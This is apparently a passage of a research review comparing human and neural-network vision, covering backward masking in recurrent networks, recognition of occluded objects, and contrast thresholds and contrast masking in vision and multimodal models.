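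Both networks became more sensitive when they had more steps for each picture. BLresnet34 reached the human level at 160 milliseconds, which the group's previous network had not done, but it outperformed people at 13 milliseconds. BLresnet18 matched the human range from 13 to 80 milliseconds and fell just short at 160. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, an earlier study by the same group, found that only models that combined successive images through lateral loops matched people.

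These streams are a weaker test of masking than they might seem. Because the researchers used the highest correlation, the next picture could stop the evidence from growing but could not reduce what had already accumulated. A slower stream also shows each picture for longer, and the researchers had no control in which the target appeared alone for the same time.

Sörensen and colleagues ran a second test with the pictures from Seijdel and colleagues' experiment, in which masks impaired people's performance most when the object had a complex background. Seijdel and colleagues had to compare networks of different depths, whereas Sörensen and colleagues could follow one network over time. They gave each network ten readouts, trained from different random starting weights, and recorded its answers at every step while the picture stayed on.

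At the first step, BLresnet34 did worse on complex backgrounds than on simple ones, but by the last step the background made almost no difference. Its early performance therefore resembled that of people shown a mask, and its late performance resembled that of people shown no mask. BLresnet18 and the older lateral networks also improved over time, but by similar amounts on every background.

Lateral loops are therefore not enough to produce the interaction between masking and background seen in people. Sörensen and colleagues think the first pass must already work well on simple pictures, as it does in BLresnet34, so that later steps mainly benefit the difficult ones. Part of the interaction may also arise because simple backgrounds leave less room for improvement, as they did in people. This test also includes no mask.

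### When the picture disappears

Sörensen and colleagues then tested masking on BLresnet34 directly. They showed the network a picture for two or eight steps, with or without a mask afterwards, and tracked how strongly the readout favoured the correct category.

When a picture was shown for two time steps without a mask, support for the correct category kept rising after the picture disappeared, but with a mask it only fell. After a picture shown for eight steps, support fell either way, though faster with the mask, so the mask made more difference after the brief presentation. Support also built up faster for objects on plain backgrounds. Both the timing and the content of the pictures therefore mattered, as they do for people.

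But without a mask, the network improved for only one step after the picture disappeared. People who saw the same pictures for 34 milliseconds without a mask performed like a network that had viewed them for more than five steps. They evidently kept processing the pictures after they disappeared, which the network could barely do.

BLresnet34 soon loses the target even without a mask, which is a serious limitation for a model of masking. The masking effect is the difference between performance with and without a mask, so a mask can have little effect on a network that would soon lose the target anyway. Rolls and colleagues recorded much longer-lasting responses to briefly shown faces in monkeys.

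Sörensen and colleagues suggest that the network lacks top-down loops, which might make its representations stronger and more stable, as attention does. Another possible explanation is that every picture stayed on for all eight steps during training, so the network never had to remember one that had vanished. The blank that follows a picture is also a new input, and it reaches every stage at once. The researchers propose training on changing sequences next. If they trained networks with and without top-down loops this way, they could find out which explanation is right.

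The Hopfield layer avoids the problem only because memory is built into it. Its update rule uses the picture only to set the starting state, and each later state depends only on the one before it. The layer can therefore hold a pattern indefinitely, whereas the brain's response to a brief picture fades.

### What nobody has measured

The table compares the two networks with the main features of the human results in the digit experiment.

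| Feature of the human results | AlexNet with a Hopfield layer | BLresnet34 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher when the mask comes later | Yes: 37% at step 2, 58% at step 256 | The mask does less harm after 8 steps than after 2 |
| The rise has a steep threshold | No test | No test |
| Reports of visibility follow a similar curve | No test | No test |
| The first response is alike at nearly all SOAs | True by design | No test |
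| A late response switches on sharply with SOA | No test | No test |
| With the same display, activity on seen and unseen trials diverges only late | No test | No test |
| Processing continues after a brief, unmasked target | Yes, by design | For one step |

In AlexNet with a Hopfield layer, the first response is the same at every SOA because the lower layers have no loops and finish processing the target before the recurrent steps begin. This result is therefore not evidence about whether training a network to recognise objects would produce the human pattern. Tang and colleagues report the recurrent layer's accuracy, but not how the size of its response to the target changes with SOA.

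BLresnet34 is better suited to the test because it has loops at early and late stages, but Sörensen and colleagues looked only at its final category predictions. To compare the stages, they would have to record each stage's activity, subtract the response to the mask alone, and apply the nonlinearity test from the digit experiment at SOAs around the network's threshold.

BLresnet34's timing would still differ from the brain's. An image passes through all the network's stages at each step, so the mask reaches the first and last stages in the same step. In the brain, the mask's signals reach lower areas before higher ones. A mask also can't damage the feedforward sweep in BLresnet34, because a target shown for just one step completes the sweep, whereas very early masks probably do damage it in people. Sörensen and colleagues suggest adding transmission delays between stages, which would also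 allow finer differences in SOA.

Searches of preprints, PubMed and the web up to early December 2026 found no study that masked a recurrent or video network and compared its early and late responses across SOAs. Maniquet and colleagues tested people with and without masks and compared them with 15 feedforward and recurrent networks, but the networks processed only unmasked still images. *A dynamic spatiotemporal normalization model captures perceptual and neural effects* reports masking in model neurons, stronger at an SOA of 250 milliseconds than at 500, but those neurons respond to gratings and can't recognise objects. *The Ignition Index* (2026) looks for an abrupt transition in language models, using their layers as a substitute for time.

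Recurrent video networks would suit the missing experiment. The model in *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025) processes one frame at a time and carries its state over to the next, so researchers could show it a target followed by a mask. "Masked" in its name refers to a training method in which the model reconstructs a mostly hidden frame.

Models that answer questions about videos may be less suitable, because some of them are poor at combining frames. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a picture appears in four pieces, either one after another or all together. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% with the pieces in sequence and 76% with them side by side, while people scored 84% and 96%. In *Time Blindness* (2025), models scored 0% at every frame rate on patterns visible only through changes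 over time, while people scored above 95% at 20 to 30 frames a second. A model that treats video frames as largely separate pictures could identify a target despite the mask simply because the frame with the mask never interferes with the earlier frame with the target.

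## How do people and networks cope with occluded objects?

Averaged over many pictures, recognition accuracy usually falls gradually as more of the object is hidden, but in a single picture, losing one small detail can make recognition drop sharply. A deep enough feedforward network recognizes heavily occluded objects almost as well as the best recurrent networks, although it needs more parameters. In people, the evidence for recurrence is mostly about timing. The brain takes longer to tell occluded objects apart than fully visible ones, and a mask impairs recognition of occluded objects more.

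### Masking pictures with holes in them

Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012), in *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, used a model of the visual pathway to predict that a mask would impair recognition most when the picture was degraded. In the model, later stages send excitation back to earlier ones. A clear picture produces signals strong enough for the model to identify the object quickly. If much of the object is missing, the first signals are weak and fit several categories, so the feedback needs many rounds to strengthen the right pattern. A mask is then more likely to arrive before this process finishes.

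Sixteen students sorted grey pictures into cannons, cars, fish, guns, keys and trumpets. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and on masked trials a patchwork of pieces from the object pictures then replaced it. Some pictures had many soft-edged holes that faded into the background, and others had a quarter of the normal contrast. The control pictures had few holes and full contrast.

The mask lowered accuracy even on the control pictures (p = 0.01), but lowered it more on pictures with many holes (p = 0.03) and on those with low contrast (p < 0.001). Masks therefore do more harm whenever the picture provides a weak signal, not only when objects are occluded, though the evidence was stronger for low contrast than for holes. The SOA of 100 milliseconds is long enough for the feedforward sweep to finish, so the mask is less likely to have disrupted the sweep here than in experiments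 with an SOA of 34 milliseconds. But it could still have stopped later stages from adding up weak evidence, with or without feedback.

Wyatte and colleagues also masked their model, which is recurrent like the two masked networks in the previous section. The model ran for 50 cycles, and a mask at cycle 25 best reproduced the students' results. When the mask came at cycle 20, a mildly degraded picture had already produced a stable pattern in the later stages, which persisted while the early stages responded to the mask. A heavily degraded picture had not yet produced a stable pattern, and the mask prevented one from forming. However, the researchers chose the mask's timing to fit the data, and they always read the model's answer at cycle 50, so an earlier mask also had longer to act.

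A later test of the same kind of model weakens the case for top-down feedback. In *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, O'Reilly, Wyatte and colleagues (2013) trained the model on 100 categories and then set its top-down connections to zero. The model then filled in missing features in its internal patterns less completely, but it recognised occluded objects just as accurately. The researchers explain that the top-down signal starts from the same incomplete evidence as the first guess, so it strengthens wrong guesses as well as right ones.

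O'Reilly and colleagues argue that the model resists occlusion because of inhibition among the units within each layer. This inhibition weakens when the input is weak, which lets faint signals through. The better of two feedforward networks was slightly more accurate than the model on complete objects, but at high levels of occlusion its accuracy fell to as little as 66% of the model's. If the model is right, lateral recurrence helps people recognise occluded objects, and top-down feedback may add detail to what they see without making their answers more accurate.

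### Digits behind debris

Spoerer and colleagues tested their small networks with real occluders, because these add misleading features and fading out part of a picture does not. In one task, fragments of other digits (10, 30 or 50 of them) covered a single digit. In the other, three to five whole digits overlapped, and the network had to name them all. Each network was trained on 100,000 pictures of the kind it would be tested on. The table gives the percentage of errors.

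| Task | Feedforward | Feedforward with larger filters | Top-down loops | Lateral loops | Both kinds of loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fragments | 6.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30 fragments | 40.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 50 fragments | 75.6 | 29.6 | 17.0 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| 3 digits | 9.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 digits | 19.6 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 11.5 |

The network with both lateral and top-down loops performed best overall. Adding top-down loops to lateral ones reduced errors under the heaviest debris and with overlapping digits, but made no significant difference under lighter debris. Larger filters, which let each unit respond to a wider patch of the image, removed much of the feedforward network's disadvantage. With four or five overlapping digits, the feedforward network with larger filters outperformed the network with only top-down loops.

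That feedforward network had learned the digits but had difficulty with the debris. After training on heavy debris, its error rate on digits with nothing in front of them was only 0.3%, lower than that of any recurrent network. Recurrence also helped with noise. Spoerer and colleagues had expected loops to be no help against random noise in the pixels, but at the highest noise level the network with both kinds of loop had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 17.4% for the feedforward network with larger filters.

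The recurrent networks also had more computational depth. The larger feedforward controls had roughly as many parameters but applied fewer successive transformations. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because lateral loops helped more than top-down loops on these tasks even though their longest route through the network is shorter (five transformations instead of eight). Still, the experiment can't show that a deeper feedforward network would have failed.

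### Slower brain signals for occluded objects

In *Beyond core object recognition*, Karim Rajaei, Yalda Mohsenzadeh and colleagues measured how long the brain takes to tell occluded objects apart, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Fifteen people saw pictures of a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle for 34 milliseconds each, with black circles covering 0%, 60% or 80% of the object. The 0% pictures also had circles, placed away from the object, so that the circles alone could not explain a difference between conditions. On half the trials, a rapid series of textures began 51 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

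The researchers trained classifiers to tell the objects apart using the MEG signals. Without a mask, the classifiers first did better than chance at 79 milliseconds for complete objects and at 123 milliseconds for objects with 60% occlusion. Their accuracy peaked at 139 and 199 milliseconds, respectively. At 80% occlusion, the classifiers never did reliably better than chance, although people still recognised the objects more often than they would have by guessing.

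A weaker signal might also take longer to become detectable. To test this, Rajaei and colleagues trained classifiers on complete objects and tested them on occluded ones at every time point, then did the reverse. If occlusion only weakened the signal, classifiers trained on complete objects should transfer better than those trained on occluded ones. They found no such difference. Patterns for occluded objects resembled earlier patterns for complete objects, which suggests that the processing itself was slower.

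At 60% occlusion, the mask reduced the classifiers' accuracy between 185 and 237 milliseconds, around the time of the unmasked peak. The mask had no significant effect for complete objects. Sixteen people who named the objects in a separate experiment showed the same pattern. However, these analyses tested each level of occlusion separately and did not directly compare the two effects. The mask's signals should also have become readable by about 130 milliseconds, so they could have interfered directly with the object's signals. The slower processing of unmasked objects is better evidence for extended processing, because no mask can have caused it.

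Rajaei and colleagues also compared the eight-layer feedforward AlexNet with a recurrent model. Both matched people on complete objects, but only the recurrent model did so on occluded ones. It needed 13 rounds of recurrent processing to match people at 60% occlusion and 43 rounds at 80%. Its internal activity accounted for part of the MEG signals after 150 milliseconds that AlexNet's did not.

The model described as recurrent was a 152-layer ResNet. The researchers grouped its layers into five stages and treated the extra layers in each stage as rounds of a loop. Unlike the steps of a true loop, those layers did not share weights, so the experiment compared an 8-layer network with a 152-layer one. The researchers acknowledge that the number of transformations is probably the key difference and that much deeper feedforward networks might do as well.

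### A comparison that takes depth into account

Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with 23 network architectures in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*. They point out that some earlier studies, such as Tang and colleagues', had compared recurrent networks with feedforward ones that were never trained on occluded pictures, and that others had used very shallow networks. They trained every network on occluded pictures and varied the networks' depth, width and number of time steps.

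Each picture shows two items of clothing (T-shirts, pullovers, bags or ankle boots) from a standard set of small grey images. The item in front covers 50% to 75% of the one behind, and the network has to name both. The training set contained 50,000 pictures and the test set 10,000. The researchers trained five copies of each network from different random starting weights.

Among networks with the same number of layers, the recurrent ones did better. Their extra parameters don't explain this, because a recurrent network that ran for only one time step had as many parameters as when it ran for longer, yet it did worse than all the others, including the feedforward ones. Recurrent networks also did better after five time steps than after two.

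Accuracy was only weakly related to the number of parameters but closely related to computational depth. For an ordinary recurrent network, Kang and colleagues calculate depth as the number of layers plus time steps. Accuracy rose with depth up to about eight transformations and then levelled off. Whether the depth came from layers or time steps made little difference.

A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers clearly outperformed most of the recurrent networks and nearly matched the best one, which ran for ten steps. The twelve-layer network also had four times as many units per layer as the basic feedforward network, so depth alone may not explain its success. However, doubling the number of units without adding layers had helped only a little.

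The researchers also made some of the deep network's layers share weights, as the steps of a recurrent loop do. This slightly reduced its accuracy, so repeating the same operation has no special advantage against occlusion. The benefit of recurrence is much higher accuracy for a given number of parameters.

Spoerer and colleagues and Rajaei and colleagues showed that more processing helps with occlusion, but these results show that the processing doesn't have to be recurrent, since a network without loops can also recognise heavily occluded objects. In the brain, recurrence is still the more plausible source of the extra processing, because the visual pathway has few areas and responses to occluded objects take longer to develop.

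### Explaining away the object in front

Kang and colleagues did find one computation, called "explaining-away", that at first seemed to occur only in recurrent networks. The term comes from probability theory, where it means that when one cause accounts for an observation, another cause becomes less likely. A network that identifies the object in front can attribute the missing parts of the object behind to the obstruction.

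Suppose that a bag covers the back of an ankle boot. Judging from the visible toe, the odds are 4 to 1 that the item is a boot, but no heel is visible. Suppose also that a heel is visible in 90% of unobstructed boots, and something like a heel in 10% of other unobstructed items. Without the bag, the lack of a heel would be nine times as likely for another item as for a boot, which would lower the odds to 4 to 9, a 31% chance of a boot. But the bag covers the place where a heel would be, so no heel would be visible in either case, and the chance of a boot stays at 80%.

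The researchers looked for this computation by comparing networks that had to name both objects with networks that had to name only the hidden one. Almost all the recurrent networks that named the front object first did better on the hidden object than those that named only the hidden object. Feedforward networks, which gave both answers at once, did slightly worse when they had to name both.

Several controls supported the interpretation:

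- Naming the hidden object first did not help networks with the front one. This is as expected, because the front object is fully visible and there is nothing to explain away. It also shows that an extra training target doesn't always help.
- Networks that named the front object first were better at naming the hidden one than networks that answered in the reverse order, when both had the same computational depth at that point.
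- After a network had named the front object, the researchers replaced its internal activity with activity from a picture that had the same hidden object but a different or rotated front object. The network then made more mistakes about the hidden object, especially if they replaced activity in the lower layers. In a matching test, the replacement had little effect on recognition of the front object.

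The order of the answers also mattered in CORnet-R, a recurrent model of the primate visual system, when it was tested on realistic scenes with 30% to 50% occlusion. Naming the front object first gave an advantage that shrank as the network ran for more steps but never disappeared.

A further experiment showed that loops aren't necessary. Kang and colleagues built feedforward networks that identified the front object at an intermediate layer and the hidden object at a later one. In all three designs, these networks recognised the hidden object better than networks that identified the objects in the reverse order. It therefore matters that the network identifies the front object before it finishes processing the hidden one. A loop makes this easy because its steps run in sequence, but layers also run in sequence. Standard feedforward networks lacked the effect because they had to identify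 both objects at the same point.

The networks also did not learn on their own to identify the front object first. The training imposed that order, though it did not require them to use the information afterwards. Kang and colleagues accept that the finding does not mean recurrent networks always explain occluders away.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in people. They showed participants an object alone for 500 milliseconds and, after a brief gap, a picture of two overlapping objects for 400 milliseconds. Participants then chose which of two items had been behind. On some trials the first object was the one that would appear in front, and on others it was a random object. The researchers used this design because participants asked to ignore the front object might identify it anyway.

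People chose correctly 76.5% of the time if they had already seen the front object and 72.5% if they had seen a random one (p < 0.001). They also responded faster after seeing the front object, in 0.935 seconds compared with 0.974. The accuracy advantage was 4.4 percentage points when the front object covered relatively little of the hidden one and 3.0 points when it covered the most.

Only 41 of the 182 people who started this online experiment passed the checks on attention, speed and accuracy, so the result comes from a small, selected group. Kang and colleagues argue that ordinary priming, in which a familiar object is easier to process, would not by itself help with a different object. But it might help indirectly, if people spent less time on the familiar object and had more time left for the hidden one. The experiment also used no mask, so it can't show how long explaining-away takes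 or whether it depends on loops in the brain.

Another network, Recon-Net, shows how a loop could cope with occlusion. It receives a picture of one object partly hiding another, and a separate picture of the object in front. Over five steps, it generates an image of the complete hidden object, compares it with what is visible and revises it. A classifier that had never trained on occluded objects recognised these reconstructions almost as well as a classifier trained on occluded objects recognised the original pictures. The basic version of Recon-Net worked only if the hidden object was in its standard position, because reconstructing an object is harder than naming it.

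### When one small detail makes the difference

Average accuracy often changes gradually with occlusion. In the human experiment by Kang and colleagues, people who had already seen the front object were right in 78.6% of the least-occluded third of trials, 78.3% of the middle third and 72.3% of the most-occluded third. But an average over many pictures can hide sudden changes in each. If ten pictures each become unrecognisable suddenly, but at ten different levels of occlusion, average accuracy falls in ten small steps.

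In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues repeatedly cropped pictures or reduced their resolution until more than half of viewers failed to identify the object. This gave them a set of minimal recognisable images, each of which became unrecognisable after one more small reduction. The Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye* reports that the experiment involved thousands of participants and describes these images as "atomic" units of recognition.

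*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) explains how to calculate the recognition gap, which is the drop in recognition when the smallest recognisable crop of an image is made slightly smaller. If 90% of people recognise the first crop and 20% recognise the smaller one, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer vision systems that Ullman and colleagues tested on the same crops. They concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked.

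However, the researchers chose crops on either side of the point where people fail. A network may depend on other details and fail at a different point, and a steep curve looks flat when measured away from its threshold. The nonlinearity test in the digit experiment has the same limitation. A fair comparison would find the smallest crops that each network can recognise.

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix searched for crops on which a network's answer changed from right to wrong after a slight change in position or size. They found many, but these differed in size and location from those found for people. On these crops, the network had a fairly large recognition gap and people had a small one. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops in recognition when they defined minimal images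 for networks. Networks therefore fail suddenly, as people do, but over different details.

Networks can depend on details confined to a small part of an image. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes a search that takes four crops of the whole picture, each with 75% of its height and width (56% of its area), then repeats this on every crop that the network still classifies correctly. Even in pictures with little texture, the features that networks needed for reliable recognition covered at most about 4% to 5% of the image. A network that relies on such small features could recognise an object behind a large occluder that left one of them visible, but fail if a small occluder covered them all.

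A gap in human data also differs from one network's wrong answer because it is a proportion of people. A gap of 0.71 means that most of them needed the same detail. A single network gives one answer to each crop, so its accuracy on that crop can only be 0% or 100%, and any change from one crop to the next must be abrupt. The closest equivalent to the human measurement would be to train many copies of a network from different starting weights and count how many fail at the same crop.

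The Ullman group attributes the human recognition gap to more than a feedforward sweep. According to the Weizmann Institute, a picture first activates candidate categories, with limited accuracy. These candidates then trigger a second stage, which interprets the parts of the object and checks whether they fit. Losing one part could make this check fail. The recognition gap shows which features people need but not when the brain uses them, so researchers could test the explanation by following minimal images with a mask at different SOAs.

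### Newer vision models under occlusion

Many current image models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) compared how well people, transformers and convolutional networks recognised objects in 80 photographs. Horizontal stripes covered the objects and were either black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene.

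In the human experiment, people saw a striped picture and then an uncovered one for 150 milliseconds each, with a mask after each, and said whether the two objects were of the same kind. The 165 people in the final analysis were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object-coloured ones and 85.5% with scene-coloured ones. The difference between black and scene-coloured stripes was small but statistically significant (p = 0.033). Scene-coloured stripes may work like camouflage by making it harder to tell where the object ends.

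Like people, most of the transformers did worse with colours from the picture, but the older convolutional networks did worst with black stripes. A standard transformer is feedforward, so a network can show this human weakness without recurrence. Rajaei and colleagues used black circles, so part of the gap in their comparison between people and older networks may depend on the colour of the occluder. King and colleagues compared people's same-or-different judgements with networks' choices among 1,000 categories, so we can compare the order of the conditions but not the accuracy.

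Training on suitable pictures can help networks recognise occluded objects. King and colleagues added stripes to a ResNet's training pictures and found that it recognised objects behind unfamiliar occluders better when the stripes used colours from each image than when they were neutral. Kang and colleagues found that networks trained only on heavily occluded objects did even better on complete ones, while networks trained on complete objects lost about 20 percentage points on occluded ones. A network's failure under occlusion may therefore be due more to its training than to its architecture.

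Larger models that accept both images and text have had difficulty with occlusion too. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 of them with questions about 1,365 constructed images in which objects partly covered one another. The models did significantly worse than people, and neither larger models nor written reasoning before the answer closed the gap. The test dates from August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The questions were also about occlusion itself, and a model could name a partly hidden object without being able to answer them.

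Some models that control robots fail more abruptly. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. When the object the robot needed was hidden, most models' success rates dropped sharply between light and heavy occlusion. When the place where it had to put the object was hidden, several models' success rates collapsed. A method that predicts how the scene looks from another viewpoint kept success rates high. The other models' failures may come from planning as well as recognition. The tests also used too few levels of occlusion to measure how steep the drop is.

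Another approach is to fill in the missing part before classifying the object. In *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026), a model that accepts images and text describes what is probably behind the occluder, and an image generator uses the description to complete the object. Classifiers recognised these objects better than objects completed by earlier methods, which relied on the generator alone. Like Recon-Net, the system uses a sequence of steps and knowledge of what objects look like. This result shows that completion can help with recognition, but it can't show that people recognise occluded objects in the same way.

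## How do networks behave near the contrast threshold?

Most networks respond to faint patterns quite differently from people, although some closely match people in how a strong pattern hides a weaker one laid over it. Contrast experiments are harder to run on networks than occlusion experiments. An object classifier can still label a half-hidden object, but it has no output for "nothing is there", so researchers need another way to find its contrast threshold.

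### Getting a threshold from a network

One way to measure a network's contrast threshold is to train a readout. In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) froze the weights of 240 trained networks and added a linear classifier to each, which learned to pick the higher-contrast image from a pair of natural images. They then tested whether the classifier could tell which of two images contained a grating, a task also used to test people. The networks were most sensitive to intermediate spatial frequencies, as people are. Networks trained on low-level tasks, such as removing noise from pictures, matched people most closely.

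Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, object that a classifier trained to compare contrasts adds a bias of its own. They instead measured the distance between a network's responses to a blank image and to a faint pattern, with no further training. If F_T and F_R are the two sets of activations, each written out as one long vector, the distance is

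S = (1/π) arccos(F_T · F_R / (|F_T| |F_R|))

S is the angle between the vectors as a fraction of a half-turn, so it is 0 if the network responds to both images in the same way. S has no natural cut-off, so researchers have to decide how large a distance counts as detection to get a threshold from it. Cai and colleagues chose the angle over other distances because it agreed best with human data, and this choice favours the networks.

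Multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, can answer in words. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed eight small open models patches of filtered noise at 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8 and asked whether there was a pattern in the image. For each spatial frequency, they fitted the proportion of "yes" answers with a Weibull function:

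P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

Here c is the contrast, α again sets where the curve rises, and β sets how steeply. The threshold is the contrast at which P is 0.5, or α(ln 2)^(1/β).

If α is 0.05 and β is 3, the model answers "yes" to 12% of the patterns at a contrast of 0.025 and to 63% at 0.05. Its threshold is 0.05 × 0.693^(1/3) = 0.044, and its contrast sensitivity is 1/0.044, or about 23.

### Why a "yes" is not the same as detection

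The Weibull function above is zero at zero contrast, so it assumes that the model never reports a pattern in a blank image. To allow for such false alarms, researchers compare the hit rate H, the proportion of "yes" answers when there is a pattern, with the false-alarm rate F, the proportion when there is none. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

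d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The index d′ measures how well the model separates patterns from blanks, and the criterion measures how strongly it is biased against answering "yes".

Suppose one model answers "yes" to 50% of faint patterns and 2% of blanks, while another answers "yes" to 98% of the same patterns and 50% of blanks. Both have a d′ of about 2.05, so they detect the patterns equally well. By the 50% rule, however, the patterns are at the first model's threshold, while the second model has no measurable threshold because it already answers "yes" to half the blanks.

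The criterion can also depend on the question. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that when language models judged texts, the criterion depended on both the model and the prompt. A two-choice test largely avoids this problem. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a network judged which of two charts showed the stronger correlation, and the threshold was the difference in correlation at which it was right 75% of the time, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy.

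### What multimodal models answered

None of the eight models matched both the shape and the height of the human sensitivity curve. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but its average error in sensitivity was 131.6, tied for the highest. LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest error, 109.8, but a correlation of 0.54. Larger models were not reliably more human-like, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had a correlation of 0.31. The models were mainly not sensitive enough at low spatial frequencies, and some were too sensitive at high ones.

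Hernández-Cámara and colleagues asked each question in 25 ways. They replaced "pattern" with words such as "structure", "motif" and "noise", added adjectives such as "visible", or changed the word order. Some models, especially the InternVL2.5 family, often changed their answers to the same image, while LLaVA-1.5 was more consistent. The researchers report how well the answers agreed, but not how far each wording moved the contrast threshold.

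Some of the disagreement may be reasonable. The images contained filtered noise, so a model could correctly answer "yes" when asked about noise and "no" when asked about a motif. Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, because a model that answered "yes" to every question would be perfectly consistent.

The sensitivity curves did predict which frequencies mattered most when two versions of InternVL3 classified photographs. Both models lost the most accuracy when the researchers removed detail, or added noise, at the frequencies where the models were most sensitive. For these two models, at least, the curves therefore reflect more than the wording of the question.

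### Vision models tested on human thresholds

Cai and colleagues tested 45 models, mostly image encoders trained on large collections of pictures. The models included DINO and DINOv2, which learn from unlabelled images; OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with text; SAM, which outlines objects; and the encoder used by the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Six of the nine tests measured the detection of faint patterns that varied in spatial frequency, colour, brightness or size. The human thresholds came from *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), a model of human contrast sensitivity based on many earlier experiments. Two tests measured contrast masking, in which a strong pattern makes a weaker one harder to detect. The last test was contrast matching, in which people adjust a clearly visible grating until its contrast looks the same as another grating's.

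For the detection and masking tests, the researchers took contrasts from half to twice the human threshold and calculated how closely the network's distances followed the same order. A score near 1 means the distance grows with contrast and depends only on how far the contrast is from the human threshold. The table shows selected results, including those for versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP that did well on masking. The matching scores are errors, so lower is better.

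| Model | Detecting a grating | Detecting it on another grating | Detecting it on noise | Matching error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| DINOv2 (base size, with registers) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-B/32, LAION-2B) | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| SAM (largest version) | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

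"No encoder" appears to be a control that compares the images directly, without a network. ColorVideoVDP is a video quality metric that explicitly models early human vision.

The networks did worst on detection. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, as people are, but no network's responses followed the human threshold curve. OpenCLIP and SAM-2 responded irregularly across frequencies. Every network the researchers examined in detail lost sensitivity faster than people do as images got dimmer. Only nine encoders scored higher than the control on the standard grating test. But the score is a coarse measure, since even ColorVideoVDP reached only 0.55.

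Cai and colleagues report better agreement on matching. Above the threshold, people see gratings of the same physical contrast as about equally strong at any spatial frequency, which is called contrast constancy. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly shared this property, except at low frequencies. But the control had a smaller matching error than all but one encoder, presumably because pixels treat all frequencies alike. A network could show contrast constancy just by passing contrast on unchanged, so this result is weak evidence of human-like processing.

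On contrast masking, however, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP did much better than the control. This is the strongest agreement between people and networks in the study.

### Contrast masking is not backward masking

A contrast-masking experiment superimposes a mask and a target pattern in the same image. The stronger the mask, the more contrast the target needs to be visible, except that a very faint mask can make a matching grating easier to detect. This exception is known as the dipper effect.

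A response that levels off as contrast rises is enough to produce the main effect. Suppose a unit's response to contrast c is c/(c + 0.1). Adding a pattern with a contrast of 0.05 to a blank image raises the response from 0 to 0.333. Adding it to a mask with a contrast of 0.5 raises the response only from 0.833 to 0.846, a change 26 times smaller.

A feedforward network can therefore show contrast masking in a single pass. The target and mask appear together, so the mask doesn't interrupt any processing, and the agreement between people and DINOv2 is not evidence about whether a later mask cuts off recurrent processing. Contrast masking and backward masking may overlap when the delay between target and mask onset (the SOA) is very short, since the brain can then blend the target with the mask.

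Cai and colleagues suggest that networks do better on contrast masking than on detection because photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a plain background. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in LPIPS, a measure of image similarity based on a network's internal features. The AlexNet version scored 0.88 and 0.84 on the two masking tests but 0.39 on detection. AlexNet is an early feedforward network, so a model can show human-like contrast masking without being recurrent or recent.

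### Recognising objects as contrast falls

Detecting an object usually takes less contrast than recognising it. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) measured recognition at eight contrast levels. Five people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 classified the same kind of pictures.

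At full contrast, people, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were right 91–94% of the time, and AlexNet 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, people were at chance (6.25%), while VGG-16 was right 17.5% of the time. The networks' answers also became increasingly concentrated in a few categories, whereas people's answers stayed fairly evenly spread.

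Geirhos and colleagues offered two explanations for the weaker networks' results. Nearly all the networks' training images had full contrast, and the networks lacked the brain's contrast gain control, which adjusts the strength of neural responses to the average contrast nearby. The researchers used the mask to limit feedback in people, but an SOA of 200 milliseconds probably left time for much of that feedback.

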